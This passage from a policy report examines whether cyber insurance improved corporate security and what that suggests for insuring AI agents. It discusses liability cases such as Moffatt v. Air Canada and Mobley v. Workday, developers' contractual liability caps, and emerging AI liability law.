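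## Did cyber insurance make companies more secure?

Cyber insurance covers part of a company's losses from hacking and data leaks. It is probably the closest precedent for insuring an AI agent like the retailer's, because the risks are technical, change quickly and are hard for an insurer to inspect. Early hopes for it were also similar. Schwarcz and Wolff recount in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025) that the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington in October 2012 to discuss how to make the market grow. Officials and companies thought insurers would improve security better than regulators could. They expected insurers to learn from claims which safeguards worked, give discounts to customers who used them, and update their requirements at each annual renewal.

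Global cyber insurance premiums grew from less than $1.5 billion in 2013 to about $16 billion in 2025, according to Pain and Romanosky (2026) in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, published by the Geneva Association, a body of insurers' chief executives. Much of the early demand followed a California law of 2002 that made companies tell residents about thefts of their personal data. Victims sued, and companies wanted insurance to pay for lawyers and settlements. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, call cyber insurance a thriving business and expect AI insurance to develop in the same way. They predict only that companies will be able to buy cover, and Abraham is the law professor who described insurers' safety work as damage control. Researchers have had much more trouble working out whether cyber insurers' customers became harder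 to hack.

### The questionnaire

A company that wants cyber insurance usually fills in a long questionnaire about whether it encrypts its data, installs software updates promptly, and uses multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password at login, such as a code from a phone.

A truthful "yes" on an insurance form can still mislead the insurer. NAIC's *Cybersecurity (H) Working Group* (2024), the minutes of a meeting of American state insurance regulators, gives the example of Change Healthcare, a medical payments processor. Before hackers broke in, the company had multi-factor authentication in some places but not on the connection staff used to reach its network remotely. A form with one box for multi-factor authentication can't record that difference.

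Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate their security. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models a company that weighs the discount it gets by exaggerating against the punishment it faces if the insurer checks after an attack. Suppose a false "yes" saves $10,000 a year, the company has a 2% yearly chance of making a claim, and the insurer audits one claim in ten. The chance of being caught is then 0.2% a year, so the company gains on average by lying unless the punishment exceeds $5 million. If the insurer audited every claim, the punishment would only have to exceed $500,000 to make lying a loss on average.

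FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment to the US Treasury from a Washington think tank, argues that insurers have not used the claims process to enforce the precautions customers said they took, because they fear losing market share or losing in court. FDD wants the government to share insurers' largest cyber losses, so it has a reason to stress the market's failings, but other critics make similar complaints. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) add in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that brokers and customers press insurers to keep the initial assessment light, so an insurer that sent in technical experts could lose the sale to a competitor that only required a form.

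### The ransomware losses

In 2019 and 2020 insurers received far more claims than they had expected for ransomware, malicious software that locks a company's files until it pays the attackers. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) cites figures showing that the average ransom payment rose from $84,116 at the end of 2019 to $220,298 in early 2021. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

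These price rises account for much of the market's apparent growth. Pain and Romanosky report that premiums grew by 27% a year between 2014 and 2022, but by only 7% a year after adjusting for price. By 2022, companies were paying nearly seven times as much as in 2014 for about 1.7 times as much insurance.

Insurers also became stricter about security. Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that they now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches laptops and servers for signs of an attack). The clearest change was that companies without certain basic safeguards had trouble getting insurance at all, whereas officials in 2012 had expected careful companies to get discounts.

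Heavy losses probably helped insurers here, since a company that one insurer turned down could not count on a less strict competitor to cover it. That advantage may not last. Pain and Romanosky report that prices have fallen in the past two years, and an insurer competing for customers has more reason to accept a weak application.

### What insurers rewarded

MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan studied cyber insurance for RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, with funding from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They reviewed the literature and interviewed people in government, insurance and other businesses, who consistently said that cyber insurance had not yet improved security as much as hoped. The researchers concluded that most of the market had used "neither carrots (financial incentives) nor sticks (security obligations)", which they attributed to years of competition for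 customers.

The study is good evidence about the market's first two decades, but it came out in June 2021, when insurers were only beginning to respond to ransomware losses. It recommended that insurers require multi-factor authentication for remote access, prompt updates, regular backups, and barriers that stop an intruder moving through a network. Insurers have since widely adopted at least the first of these requirements, so the finding about sticks is partly out of date.

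Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen has more recent evidence about the carrots. In research that Pain and Romanosky summarise, Ning studied contracts that one of the largest insurance brokers sold in the United States between 2019 and 2022. Ning could compare two measures of a company's security, its own answers to a survey and a score from an outside firm. Specialists calculate such scores by scanning a company's systems from the internet for weaknesses and infections.

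Applicants' own answers helped predict which of them got insurance, but the outside scores did not. The scores also made no meaningful difference to the premium, even though such scores have been useful in predicting incidents. Insurers protected themselves mainly by capping how much cover they sold, especially to large companies. A cap limits the insurer's losses but does not reward the customer for better security.

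Ning's results do not show that insurers ignored security, because companies that described themselves as secure were more likely to get cover. We would expect this if insurers had minimum conditions and used a form to check them. Insurers may also have had good reasons not to rely on the scores. Many smaller insurers have no access to them, and the firms that produce them sometimes revise old scores after an incident, which makes the scores look more predictive than they were.

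*The supply of cyber risk insurance* (Eling, Kartasheva and Ning, 2024) suggests why insurers might prefer caps. A few cyber losses are enormous, nobody knows how likely those are, and customers know more about their own systems than insurers do. An insurer can therefore be fairly sure that a $5 million limit will hold, but much less sure that a 10% discount is the right size.

Even an accurate discount may be too small to matter. Pain and Romanosky point out that a company is unlikely to spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy that would pay at most $100,000. The company has a much stronger reason to spend the money if it can't get the policy without those security measures and an important customer requires it to be insured.

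### What companies did to get insured

Surveys suggest that many companies improve their defences to qualify for insurance. Pain and Romanosky cite a Delinea survey in which 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In another, by Sophos, 76% had invested more in security in order to apply. More than 70% of respondents to a survey for At-Bay considered cyber insurance important or critical and reported spending more on security in the previous year.

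Delinea and Sophos sell security products and At-Bay sells cyber insurance, so all three benefit if readers conclude that companies need to spend more. Companies might also have bought some of these products without pressure from insurers, since security budgets were growing. A manager filling in a survey may credit the insurer with a purchase that the head of security had been requesting for years.

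The insurer might still have been the deciding factor in such a case. FDD reports that heads of security find it useful to talk to insurers when persuading their boards to approve stronger measures. A letter refusing insurance could help the retailer's engineer in the same way, because her colleagues couldn't dismiss it as a guess, as they can her estimate of a leak.

Insurers do turn some applicants away. Allianz says it declined to insure a financial company with inadequate protection for its network and devices, and an airport that lacked multi-factor authentication for remote access and managed its backups poorly. It is not clear from Allianz's account, which Pain and Romanosky include, whether either applicant then fixed the problem. If the airport went without insurance instead, the refusal did not make its passengers safer.

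Insurers also warn customers about newly discovered flaws. Corvus Insurance's *Q1 Ransomware Report* says the company alerted customers to a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, a day before the flaw appeared in the American government's database. At the regulators' meeting, Daniel Woods of the insurer Coalition said that a small business may have thousands of flaws to deal with each month and cannot fix them all, so Coalition tries to identify the few that criminals are most likely to exploit.

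Coalition puts only mild pressure on customers to act on the warnings. It says it will still pay a claim if they ignored an alert about the flaw that caused it, but will want to see the flaw fixed before renewing the policy. This protects customers from losing their cover over one missed email, but it also creates some moral hazard. Many customers also don't use the services included in their policies. In another survey that Pain and Romanosky cite, nearly a third of respondents did not know of any free risk management services in their policy.

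### Which safeguards go with fewer claims

Insurers were supposed to discover which safeguards work, and they have made some progress. Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, reviewed academic studies and industry reports that measured the effect of security measures. The two that consistently ranked highest were reducing the number of systems that outsiders can reach from the internet, which came first, and installing updates quickly. Woods and Seymour both worked at Coalition, which scans customers' systems for these problems, but some of the research they reviewed came from competitors and academics.

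The insurance broker Marsh ranked safeguards differently. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compared customers' answers about 12 common safeguards with their incident records. Marsh McLennan (2023) announced that the best safeguard was automated hardening, which applies secure settings to computers without relying on someone to remember. The table shows some associations that brokers and insurers have reported.

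| Comparison | Reported difference | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Automated hardening, against none | Nearly six times less likely to have an incident | Marsh McLennan |
| Remote control of computers open to the internet, against not | 2.5 times more likely to make a claim | Coalition, in NAIC |
| One brand of remote-access system, against others | Five times as many claims | Coalition, in NAIC |
| Software its maker no longer supports, against supported software | Three times as many claims | Coalition (2023) |
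| At least one serious flaw left unfixed, against none | 33% more likely to make a claim | Coalition |

These comparisons can't show how much each safeguard would help a company that adopted it. A company that sets up its computers automatically probably has a larger and more competent security team that also does many other things well, so some of the sixfold difference must come from the team. The advice is still plausible, because criminals can't break in through a service they can't reach.

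The findings about multi-factor authentication reflect less well on insurers, who had firmly demanded it. Woods told the regulators about one study in which it prevented 99% of break-ins to individual accounts, and another, by Marsh, in which it reduced claims less than any of ten other safeguards did. These findings can both be right. If a company protects 9,999 accounts but forgets an old one that belongs to a former contractor, each protected account is much safer, but a hacker can still get into the company through the old one.

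Cybersecurity Dive reports that, in Marsh's data, multi-factor authentication helped only when companies used it for all access to critical and sensitive systems. Those companies were 1.4 times less likely to suffer damage, a reduction of about 29%. A company that installed it for only some staff could still report having it on an insurance application while getting almost none of the benefit.

Later research by Marsh found similar results. Its 2025 study found that multi-factor authentication designed to resist phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away their login details, made a breach 9% less likely than ordinary kinds did, TechIntelPro reports. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious one, according to Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan Research Finds Cyber Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Likelihood*. Rehearsals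 mostly prepare people for the aftermath of a break-in, so the second result may again reflect the kind of company that holds them.

Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a safeguard matters more than whether it has one, so public policies that require specific safeguards are unlikely to reduce risk. An insurer's list of conditions has the same weakness, because a company may meet the conditions but implement the safeguards too poorly to provide the protection the insurer expected.

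### Whether harm fell

None of this directly shows that insurance reduced attacks on insured companies. Coalition told the regulators that its customers made 64% fewer claims than the market average, but it chooses its customers, and most of them are small businesses. Suppose half of all companies have a 1% yearly chance of a claim and half have a 3% chance. An insurer that accepted only the first half would have 50% fewer claims than average even if it prevented no attacks.

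Insurers can profit from this kind of selection. Global Reinsurance's *All Bitsight articles* describes a study of 62,000 organisations by the broker Gallagher Re. The study suggested that insurers could cut the share of premiums they pay out in claims by up to 16% by dropping the riskiest organisations. Hackers could still steal customer data from the organisations that were dropped.

In *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security*, Jasiak, MacKenzie and Tuvaandorj (2025) combined two official Canadian surveys from 2021 covering 8,377 businesses, 22% of which had suffered a cyber incident that year. After adjusting for other characteristics, they found that insured businesses were about 4.3 percentage points less likely to have had an incident. That difference is roughly a fifth of the average rate, which would be a substantial benefit if insurance caused it.

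The result is weak, though. It passes only a lenient statistical test, which would wrongly detect an effect about one time in ten when there was none. The survey also covers only one year, so we can't see whether companies became safer after buying insurance or were safer already. The comparison could also make insurance look less useful than it was, because companies at higher risk were more likely to buy it in Ning's American data, and the same may have been true in Canada.

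Ning found no sign that companies' risk went up after they bought insurance, whether measured by outside security scores or by incidents. This is mildly reassuring about the moral hazard that worries Abraham and Schwarcz, but it is not evidence of the decrease in risk that officials hoped for in 2012.

According to Pain and Romanosky, the median yearly loss from cyber incidents rose from $190,000 to almost $3 million in 15 years. This rise is weak evidence about whether insurance made companies more secure, because losses could have risen this much even if insurance worked very well for the companies that bought it. Criminals became better organised in that time, companies put more of their business online, and even now only about one in ten small and medium-sized companies worldwide has cyber insurance.

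A better test would compare companies whose insurers began to require multi-factor authentication in, say, 2021 with similar companies whose insurers did not, counting successful attacks on both groups before and after that date. Insurers and brokers hold most of the records such a study would need. FDD proposes that the government require insurers to share anonymised claims data in return for help with their largest losses.

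### Ransoms and secrecy

Insurance can also shift harm to people without a policy. If insurers pay ransoms, criminals have more money and more reason to attack others. After French officials raised this concern, the insurer AXA announced in 2021 that it would stop selling new policies in France that covered ransom payments.

Perdikakis (2026), in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand*, shows in a theoretical model that the effect depends on what the policy covers. The largest ransom a company will pay is

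b + R − B

where b is what refusing would cost it, R is what the insurer contributes if it pays the ransom, and B is what the insurer contributes if it refuses. Suppose refusing would cost a company $1 million in lost business. Without insurance, it would pay up to $1 million. If the insurer contributes $400,000 towards a ransom and nothing towards lost business, it would pay up to $1.4 million. But if the insurer covers all of the lost business and none of the ransom, the company has no reason to pay anything.

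Hackers who can read the policy would see this and demand less. If they can't read it, they must guess what it covers, and the deterrent is weaker. Insurance can then raise ransoms, particularly for companies that could not have paid alone. Perdikakis finds that limiting insurers' contributions to ransoms could restore the advantage. The model leaves out moral hazard and assumes that insurance does not change the chance of an attack, so it can't show whether insurance encourages more attacks.

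In the model, hackers who don't get a ransom make money from the stolen data instead. The company may be fully insured against its own losses from refusing to pay, but the people whose details the hackers sell are not. So a policy that helps companies and hurts hackers could still leave the retailer's customers worse off.

Insurers also pay for help after an attack, such as investigators, public relations advice and credit monitoring for people whose data leaked. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, another theoretical study, finds that insurance usually leads companies to do less to prevent a breach and more to limit the damage afterwards. Customers are better off with quick help than with none, but they would prefer that the breach had been prevented.

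Sometimes the help reduces a company's liability without improving its security, and makes the next attack harder to prevent. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how insurers bring in lawyers early so that what investigators find is less likely to become evidence in a lawsuit. Woods told the regulators that some investigators have stopped writing down their findings. The company may then never learn exactly how the hackers got in, and its insurer loses the information it needs to work out which safeguards failed.

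### Would AI insurance repeat this?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI liability insurers to fail for the same reasons. Companies rarely have to report AI failures, and victims of malicious software may never find out that a criminal used AI to write it. AI systems are at least as hard to inspect as computer networks. There is little agreement on what makes them safe beyond general ideas such as testing and audits, so insurers would not know which safeguards to require. One fault in a widely used model could also produce claims from many customers at once, which gives insurers a reason to sell less cover.

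Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers will probably set premiums by a company's size and industry. Insurers can stay solvent this way, but a company that spends heavily on safety will pay about as much as a careless competitor. They make an exception for visible, frequent harms, such as crashes of self-driving cars, because insurers could build up good records of them. They want governments to require reports, tests and audits of AI early on. Congress waited until 2022, ten years after the meeting in Washington, to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents.

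Trout, who says he finished the underlying research before joining an AI insurer, thinks they are too pessimistic. He agrees that questionnaires were inadequate, but points out that some cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously. An insurer can also test an AI system directly and fairly cheaply by having people try to make it misbehave. CSIS is less impressed by the precedent. It observes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way for insurers to verify customers' precautions.

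Trout also argues that a crude premium is better than none, because it still rises with the amount of risky activity. If an insurer charged the retailer ten cents for every conversation its agent handled, a million conversations a year would cost $100,000. That premium would give the retailer a reason to keep the agent away from questions that a web page could answer, but no reason to hire reviewers.

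Trout's answer to that problem is for insurers to "raise the floor" by requiring every customer to meet a safety standard before they sell it a policy. This could work for the retailer where a discount would not. If the retailer bears only a tenth of the cost of a leak, reviewers cost it $20,000 a year and save it $10,000. Once an insurer covers the retailer's share of leaks, that $10,000 saving goes to the insurer, which therefore can't afford to offer a bigger discount for hiring reviewers. Even the full $10,000 discount would only restore the incentive the retailer had without insurance, and reviewers would still cost it $10,000 a year more than they saved.

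If the insurer instead refuses to cover the agent without reviewers, the retailer will hire them if the policy is worth at least $10,000 a year more to it than the premium. An insurer that knew the risk exactly would have no reason to insist on reviewers, because it could charge an extra $10,000 and keep the customer. An insurer would insist if it could not tell how much riskier the agent was without reviewers, or if it feared that the same fault would affect many customers at once. Cyber insurers were in roughly that position after the ransomware losses. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers' ignorance to make discounts useless, but the same ignorance could lead AI insurers to set conditions.

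The insurer would still have to check that the reviewers were doing their job. If each check takes four minutes, a reviewer can get through 15 conversations an hour. If the retailer's records show one employee approving 200 refunds an hour, most of those refunds can't have been properly checked. The retailer has then met the condition only on paper, like a company that protects every account except the one a hacker uses.

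## Who pays when an AI system causes harm?

With the retailer's figures, the reviewers are worth their cost only if the retailer bears at least a fifth of the cost of a leak. Liability insurance doesn't determine that share, because it pays only what the policyholder already owes. The share depends on what customers can claim from the retailer, what the retailer can claim from the agent's developer, and how many customers never claim.

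### Negligence, product liability and contract

Under negligence law, someone who suffers a loss can claim it from a person or company that owed her reasonable care and failed to take it. She has to prove the carelessness and that it caused her loss. Under product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, sometimes even if the maker was careful. If the defect is in the design, though, many American courts ask whether a safer design would have been worth its cost. They look for evidence like the $15.30 package that Ford left off the Pinto.

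A retailer and an AI developer can agree in a contract beforehand which of them will pay for a loss, but the contract can't stop a customer who never signed it from suing either of them.

Software makers have mostly faced liability only under their contracts. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball gives several reasons. Most lawsuits over accidents concern physical harm, which is hard to trace to a piece of software. Courts have never settled what a careful programmer would do. Software companies also disclaim liability in the terms users must accept, which courts stopped makers of physical goods from doing decades ago. Ball doubts that AI developers will keep this protection for long, because judges can extend liability to them without new legislation.

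Suppose a retailer's AI agent tells a customer that she has 90 days to return a $1,000 sofa, when the limit is 30, and she buys it for that reason. If the retailer refuses to take it back and she sues, the retailer may owe her up to $1,000. It could then try to recover the money from the agent's developer. If she doesn't sue, she bears the loss herself.

### A passenger against an airline

Jake Moffatt sued Air Canada over an answer from its chatbot. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It said passengers could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied within a week, but received no refund.

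*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "responsible for its own actions" and called the argument remarkable. He held that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

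Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that its statement was wrong, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that Moffatt lost money as a result. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another, or to check one against the other.

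The two flights cost 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate. The tribunal awarded the difference, $650.88, as damages. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total order to $812.02.

The decision does not settle the law, though it is often cited as if it did. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline, which described a contract term that might have protected it but never produced the text. A better-prepared company might do better, particularly if its chatbot warned customers to check what it told them. The chatbot's supplier had no part in the case, so the decision does not address whether the retailer could pass such a loss back to a developer.

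Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued a claim of $880 for 15 months, which few people would do. If one in 100 misled passengers did the same and won, the airline would pay about $8 for every $651 its passengers lost.

### Suing the maker of a hiring tool

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday for discrimination and named no employer as a defendant (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He got none of the jobs, and the rejections often came within minutes, according to his complaint.

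American discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Mobley did not apply for jobs at Workday. But the main federal statute, Title VII, also covers "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argues that a company becomes an agent when employers delegate part of their hiring to it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but accepted this theory for his disparate impact claims, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group whatever their purpose. She read the complaint as describing Workday's software as taking part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than mechanically applying employers' criteria.

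Chang argues that Workday can be an employer's agent even though the employer can't see how its software ranks people. An agent normally works under someone's control, but Chang says the employer need only have the right to control it. Workday's customers keep that right because they can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. On this view, a company that scores applicants can be an agent, while one that only stores their applications in a database is not.

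In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 across the country to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday. On June 22, 2026, she let most of the latest version of the lawsuit proceed. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she ruled that California's discrimination law can protect applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let stand a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. Workday replied that its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

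*Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in July the judge refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claim because an appeal would not bring the case closer to its end. Workday argues that the federal age discrimination law does not give job applicants a disparate-impact claim, and HR Dive notes that it can cite two federal appeals courts that agree. If a higher court eventually sides with Workday, the age claim could fail without a court deciding whether a software company can be an employer's agent.

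More than 15,000 people have joined that claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse the other group claims, which it says could involve millions of applicants. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined, since each employer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence against bias, because nearly everyone who joins a lawsuit over rejections has been rejected, so their experiences will look alike whether or not the software is biased.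 A useful test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with the features on and off. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it.

Suing Workday, as Mobley did, has a practical advantage over suing employers. Each employer accounted for only some of his rejections, and only Workday could fix the software. A judgment against Workday would give it a reason to do so for all its customers. The company says more than 11,500 organisations use its products. Employers would still be liable for their own discrimination.

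The case is unlikely to help the retailer's lawyers much with refunds, because the agency theory depends on statutes that name agents. A customer misled about a sofa would have to rely on other law.

### What developers promise in their contracts

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (as of November 2026) and OpenAI's *Services Agreement* (May 2025 version) divide losses in much the same way.

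| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Most the developer owes the customer on an ordinary claim | The customer's fees for the past 12 months | What the customer paid in the past 12 months, unless the developer was grossly negligent or acted wilfully |
| Lawsuits against the customer that the developer pays for | Intellectual property claims over paid use of the service, its training data or its outputs | Intellectual property claims over the service |
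| Lawsuits against the developer that the customer pays for | Claims over the customer's inputs, or over use that breaks certain rules | Claims over the customer's content or applications, or over use that breaks the agreement |
| Who must check the outputs | The customer | The customer |

Under OpenAI's separate *Service Terms*, its promise also covers outputs for Enterprise customers. Both developers also exclude liability for most indirect losses, such as lost profits, which is ordinary in the software business. ConductAtlas, a company that tracks online terms, found similar clauses at 292 of 352 platforms in its *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages*, and still listed OpenAI's in July 2026.

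Suppose the retailer pays a developer $300,000 a year and a fault in the developer's system causes the $10 million leak. Under a cap of 12 months' fees, the retailer could recover at most 3% of the loss, and perhaps less if some of the costs are judged to be indirect. The retailer and its customers would bear at least $9.7 million. CSIS describes the same pattern across the industry, with caps shifting the remaining risk from developers to deployers and then to consumers.

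The cap also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent the leak. If the yearly chance of a leak is 2%, the developer's expected payment to this retailer is $6,000 a year, while the expected loss is $200,000. A developer with 1,000 such customers would have a contractual reason to spend up to $6 million a year to prevent expected losses of $200 million. It has other reasons to prevent leaks, such as the risk of losing customers, but those would have to make up for the $194 million difference.

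Moving the whole loss to the developer would create moral hazard, because the retailer decides how many records the agent can reach and whether an employee checks a refund. A higher cap with a deductible would leave both companies exposed to losses. A large retailer might be able to negotiate that, but a florist who clicks "I agree" gets the standard terms and is also less likely to employ anyone who can test the agent.

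The retailer may end up paying even if a customer sues the developer, which has more money. The customer has no contract with the developer, so the cap does not limit what she can claim from it. But if the retailer has built its agent on OpenAI's model and she sues OpenAI over what the agent did, the retailer has promised to pay OpenAI's damages and legal costs, and the cap does not apply to that promise.

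Anthropic's customers must also tell their users not to rely on the model's factual statements without checking them. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal thought it unreasonable to expect customers to check the airline's chatbot against its website. A retailer in British Columbia could therefore give its customers the warning Anthropic requires, and a tribunal could still excuse them for ignoring it.

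### Why copyright is different

By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic had all promised to protect customers against some copyright claims, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms contain no similar promise for customers whose AI agent injures someone, discriminates or helps a fraudster. Copyright may be treated differently because its plaintiffs are identifiable, its damages can be estimated, and business buyers refused to sign without protection.

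Intellectual property and training methods accounted for 60% of the AI lawsuits that RAND studied. Publishers and authors know what they own, have lawyers and can search a model's output for their work. By contrast, many of Mobley's fellow applicants can't tell whether an AI system scored them.

Authors sued Anthropic for copyright infringement over books it had used to train its models. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on the books was lawful, but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. CSIS reports that the money comes from the company's own balance sheet.

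American copyright law sets damages for each work, normally between $750 and $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. An author doesn't have to prove any loss. For half a million books, the total could be anywhere from $375 million to $75 billion, so nobody could have forecast it with much confidence in 2023. But the indemnities cover claims against customers, and a customer that publishes one infringing picture faces a claim over one work. Those damages are easier to bound than the cost of an injury caused by an AI agent, or of a biased hiring tool used on a million applicants.

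The evidence that buyers forced the change is circumstantial. The promises generally did not extend to people using free versions, which suggests that developers saw the promises as a way to win paying customers. Seven companies were making similar offers by the end of the same year, which also looks like competition. But neither fact shows that buyers had refused to sign without an indemnity, or that they cared less about injury and discrimination. They may have asked for protection against those too and failed to get it.

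Control over the risk may explain the terms better. A developer chooses its training data, and a customer can't check it. Whether an agent discriminates or pays a fraudster depends partly on what the customer connects it to and who supervises it. The exclusions fit this explanation. Anthropic won't pay for claims that arise because the customer altered an output, combined it with other technology or supplied infringing material. OpenAI excludes claims that would not have arisen without the customer's application.

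If OpenAI fails to maintain its promised security measures, the customer can claim indirect losses that the agreement would otherwise exclude, but the 12-month cap still applies. OpenAI controls those measures, so control alone doesn't explain the cap. OpenAI may have kept it because a serious breach could hurt thousands of customers at once.

The copyright indemnity may also have been cheap to give, because the developer expected to defend the main claim anyway. Authors who object to how a company trained its model will usually sue that company, as they did with Anthropic. Covering customers against the same claim added little to the developer's costs, whereas covering them against every mistake an agent makes could add a great deal.

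The legal department may be satisfied with an indemnity that covers none of the engineer's concerns, such as losses from a leak or from a customer believing a false statement.

### How new laws would move the loss

Victims of AI failures have trouble proving their cases. Tran (2026) explains in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the systems are opaque, that they change with new data, and that several companies may have shaped the result. The law may not settle which of them is responsible. If a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company's liability is fairly clear but the developer's is not. Suing across borders also costs more. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead.

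The European Union tried to make lawsuits over harm from AI systems easier for claimants with two proposals. One, the AI Liability Directive, which the EU never adopted, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output.

The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law. It counts software, including AI, as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. If the technology makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court can presume one when the victim shows it is likely. Companies can't use a contract to avoid liability to an injured person.

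The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A customer could claim under it if faulty AI software made her kettle overheat and burn her, but not if the retailer's agent wrongly told her that the kettle was too old to return. An applicant in Mobley's position could not claim under it either. The directive therefore shifts losses towards developers mostly where the harm is physical and a court would already recognise it as serious.

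In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to report the risks of their systems and the safeguards they use. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the law limits financial penalties to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed SB 1047, which relied more on liability.

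SB 53's limit applies to penalties under that law, so it shouldn't stop victims from suing for negligence. Schwarcz and Wolff, who expect little from AI liability insurers, support the choice to rely on reporting rather than liability. Reports could also help victims, because a developer that has publicly described a danger will find it harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it.

Ball would prefer to rely on contracts. He imagines AI systems negotiating terms for each use of an agent. A florist would get more protective terms than a hospital, and developers would be protected from ordinary lawsuits in return. This would suit the retailer, which could pay more for an agent whose developer accepted more of the risk.

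The main difficulty, as a reader's comment under Ball's essay points out, is that the hardest liability cases involve a careless developer and an injured stranger with no contract between them. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but the two companies negotiating would both save money by keeping it low, and the outsider would not be there to object. Lawmakers would have to set a minimum, which means deciding how much the developer owes the outsider, the same question courts face now.

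Ball also accepts that his system would not cover catastrophes and that the threat of lawsuits does little to make managers prepare for such events. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so victims or the government bear the rest of the loss.

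## What do companies demand before they buy AI?

The developer's liability cap would leave the retailer and its customers with most of the cost of a large leak, so the retailer has good reason to look for problems before it signs. It can make the developer answer questions, ask to see reports by outsiders, and write contract terms that let it test the agent. The retailer would learn a lot about how the agent will treat customers from some of these demands and almost nothing from others.

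### Questionnaires

Companies usually start by asking the supplier to fill in a questionnaire. The *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, helps suppliers assess themselves against a list of AI controls in areas such as governance, security and privacy. The list incorporates parts of several existing standards, according to the Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025). A shared questionnaire saves everyone work, but suppliers still write their own answers.

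General security questionnaires can also leave out the most important questions about an agent. Reco, a security software vendor, points out that they are designed for products that do only what users click, so they don't cover how far a product can act alone or when a person has to approve an action. A developer could answer such a form truthfully and still sell the retailer an agent that gives a refund to anyone who asks for one.

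The best evidence about what suppliers write comes from sales to American local governments. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed copies of a form with 23 open questions. Suppliers gave no performance results in 21 of them, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without a number. One supplier answered the performance question with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which measures time saved rather than errors. Suppliers were better at explaining what their products were for.

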